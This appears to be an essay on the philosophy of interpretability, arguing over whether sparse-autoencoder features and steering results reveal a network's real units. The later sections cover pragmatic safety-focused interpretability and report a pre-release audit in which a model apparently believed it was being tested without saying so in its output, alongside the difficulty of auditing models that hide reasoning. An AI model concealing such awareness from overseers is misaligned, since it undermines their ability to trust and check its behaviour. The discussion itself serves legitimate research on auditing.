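Philosophers of language use catalogues differently. Meaning holism is the view that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Grindrod and others have argued that language models fit this view. A model represents a word as a point in a space, and two models can represent the same meaning with different coordinates if the word has the same neighbours in both. This is close to structural realism, since the meaning depends on the word's neighbours rather than its coordinates.

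SAE features suggest a rival account. "King" might get its meaning from parts such as royal, masculine and leader rather than from being near "queen". One argument for this is that the features must be parts of the activation because adding them rebuilds it. Grindrod replies that if we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be identical. We could rebuild the words by combining columns, but the columns wouldn't be parts of what the words mean. The reply is sound, and it applies to the network's units as well as to meanings.

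Grindrod also examined individual features. When a small model processes "growing" near the start of *Moby Dick*, four features are noticeably active. One responds to forms of "grow", one to the ending "-ing", one to words that predict "me" or "myself", and one mostly to verbs about parts of the body. The "grow" feature carries nearly all of the meaning, so the word has hardly been broken down. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma Scope includes salt, roofs, air conditioning and pilot credentials, which don't look like basic meanings from which others are built. The sample is small, but it counts against the idea that current dictionaries contain such basic meanings.

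Grindrod concludes that features belong in the same web of relations as words, provided that we can count the features. Counting them is difficult because there is another direction between any two, so a space contains infinitely many. Grindrod answers that we wouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for those two, but Bhalla and colleagues found temperatures arranged along a line, where there is another temperature between any two. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as "tall", are continuous. Listing these as separate entries requires choosing where to divide the line.

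### Steering with a feature

The most persuasive evidence for a feature is often a demonstration that changing it changes the model's behavior. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature far enough, Claude talked about little else and identified itself as the bridge. It is natural to infer that the feature must be real. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued similarly in 1983 that we should believe in electrons because experimenters can use them to change other things.

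An intervention shows that a direction has effects but does not show that it is the network's own unit, because almost any direction in a network can be used to change something. Suppose the next layer reads only the first coordinate of the residual stream. Adding 5 units along (0.6, 0.8) raises that coordinate by 3, and adding 5 units along (0.8, 0.6) or (0.8, −0.6) raises it by 4. All three directions steer the network, although the direction the layer reads is (1, 0). A direction has no effect only if it is at right angles to (1, 0).

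Successful steering does not prove that a direction is a unit, since by that test neurons and the directions in partly random SAEs would be units too. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, and Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs did as well as ordinary ones at targeted edits.

*Neuron Persona Library* catalogues Qwen3-8B's answers to "Who are you?" when the model is steered along the output direction of each of its 442,368 MLP neurons, first up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, steering with neuron 271 in layer 7 made it answer "I am a smallpox virus."

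The neuron is certainly part of the network, but the reply is weak evidence of what the neuron normally does. The first push was 1.25 times as long as the residual stream's typical vector, and the catalogue's makers reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the other prompts in the batch were different. The clearest personas were more reliable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in every rerun.

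Steering can provide better evidence if researchers compare the effect of pushing along a feature's direction with the effects of pushing along others. In the example above, a push of 5 units has its largest effect along (1, 0), where it raises the coordinate by 5, and the effect shrinks as the direction turns away. If a catalogued direction showed the same peak at strengths the network normally reaches, that would be some reason to think a later layer reads it. Failure on one prompt proves little, because steering with the same feature may work on another, as it did with the feature for green hex codes.

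### Whether usefulness is enough

A pragmatist can accept all this and say that a catalogue only needs to be useful. The largest interpretability teams have moved in this direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that isn't mentioned in a model's output and finding what caused the behaviour.

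Some of the new tools have no catalogue. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the method in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention it.

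These decisions show what the teams expect to be useful, not that networks have no definite parts. The pragmatic standard is enough for many uses. Someone who filters spam with a feature can measure how often the filter is wrong without knowing whether the network has a spam unit.

Audits are harder because the right answer is often unknown. Lindsey says one reason for the change is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. If a feature suggests that a model is hiding something, an auditor can't simply check this against what the model wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by checking their findings with other methods. Without such checks, the auditor has to rely on how the feature behaved in earlier tests and assume that it still tracks the same thing in the new situation. The feature's past usefulness alone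 doesn't establish this assumption about the network.
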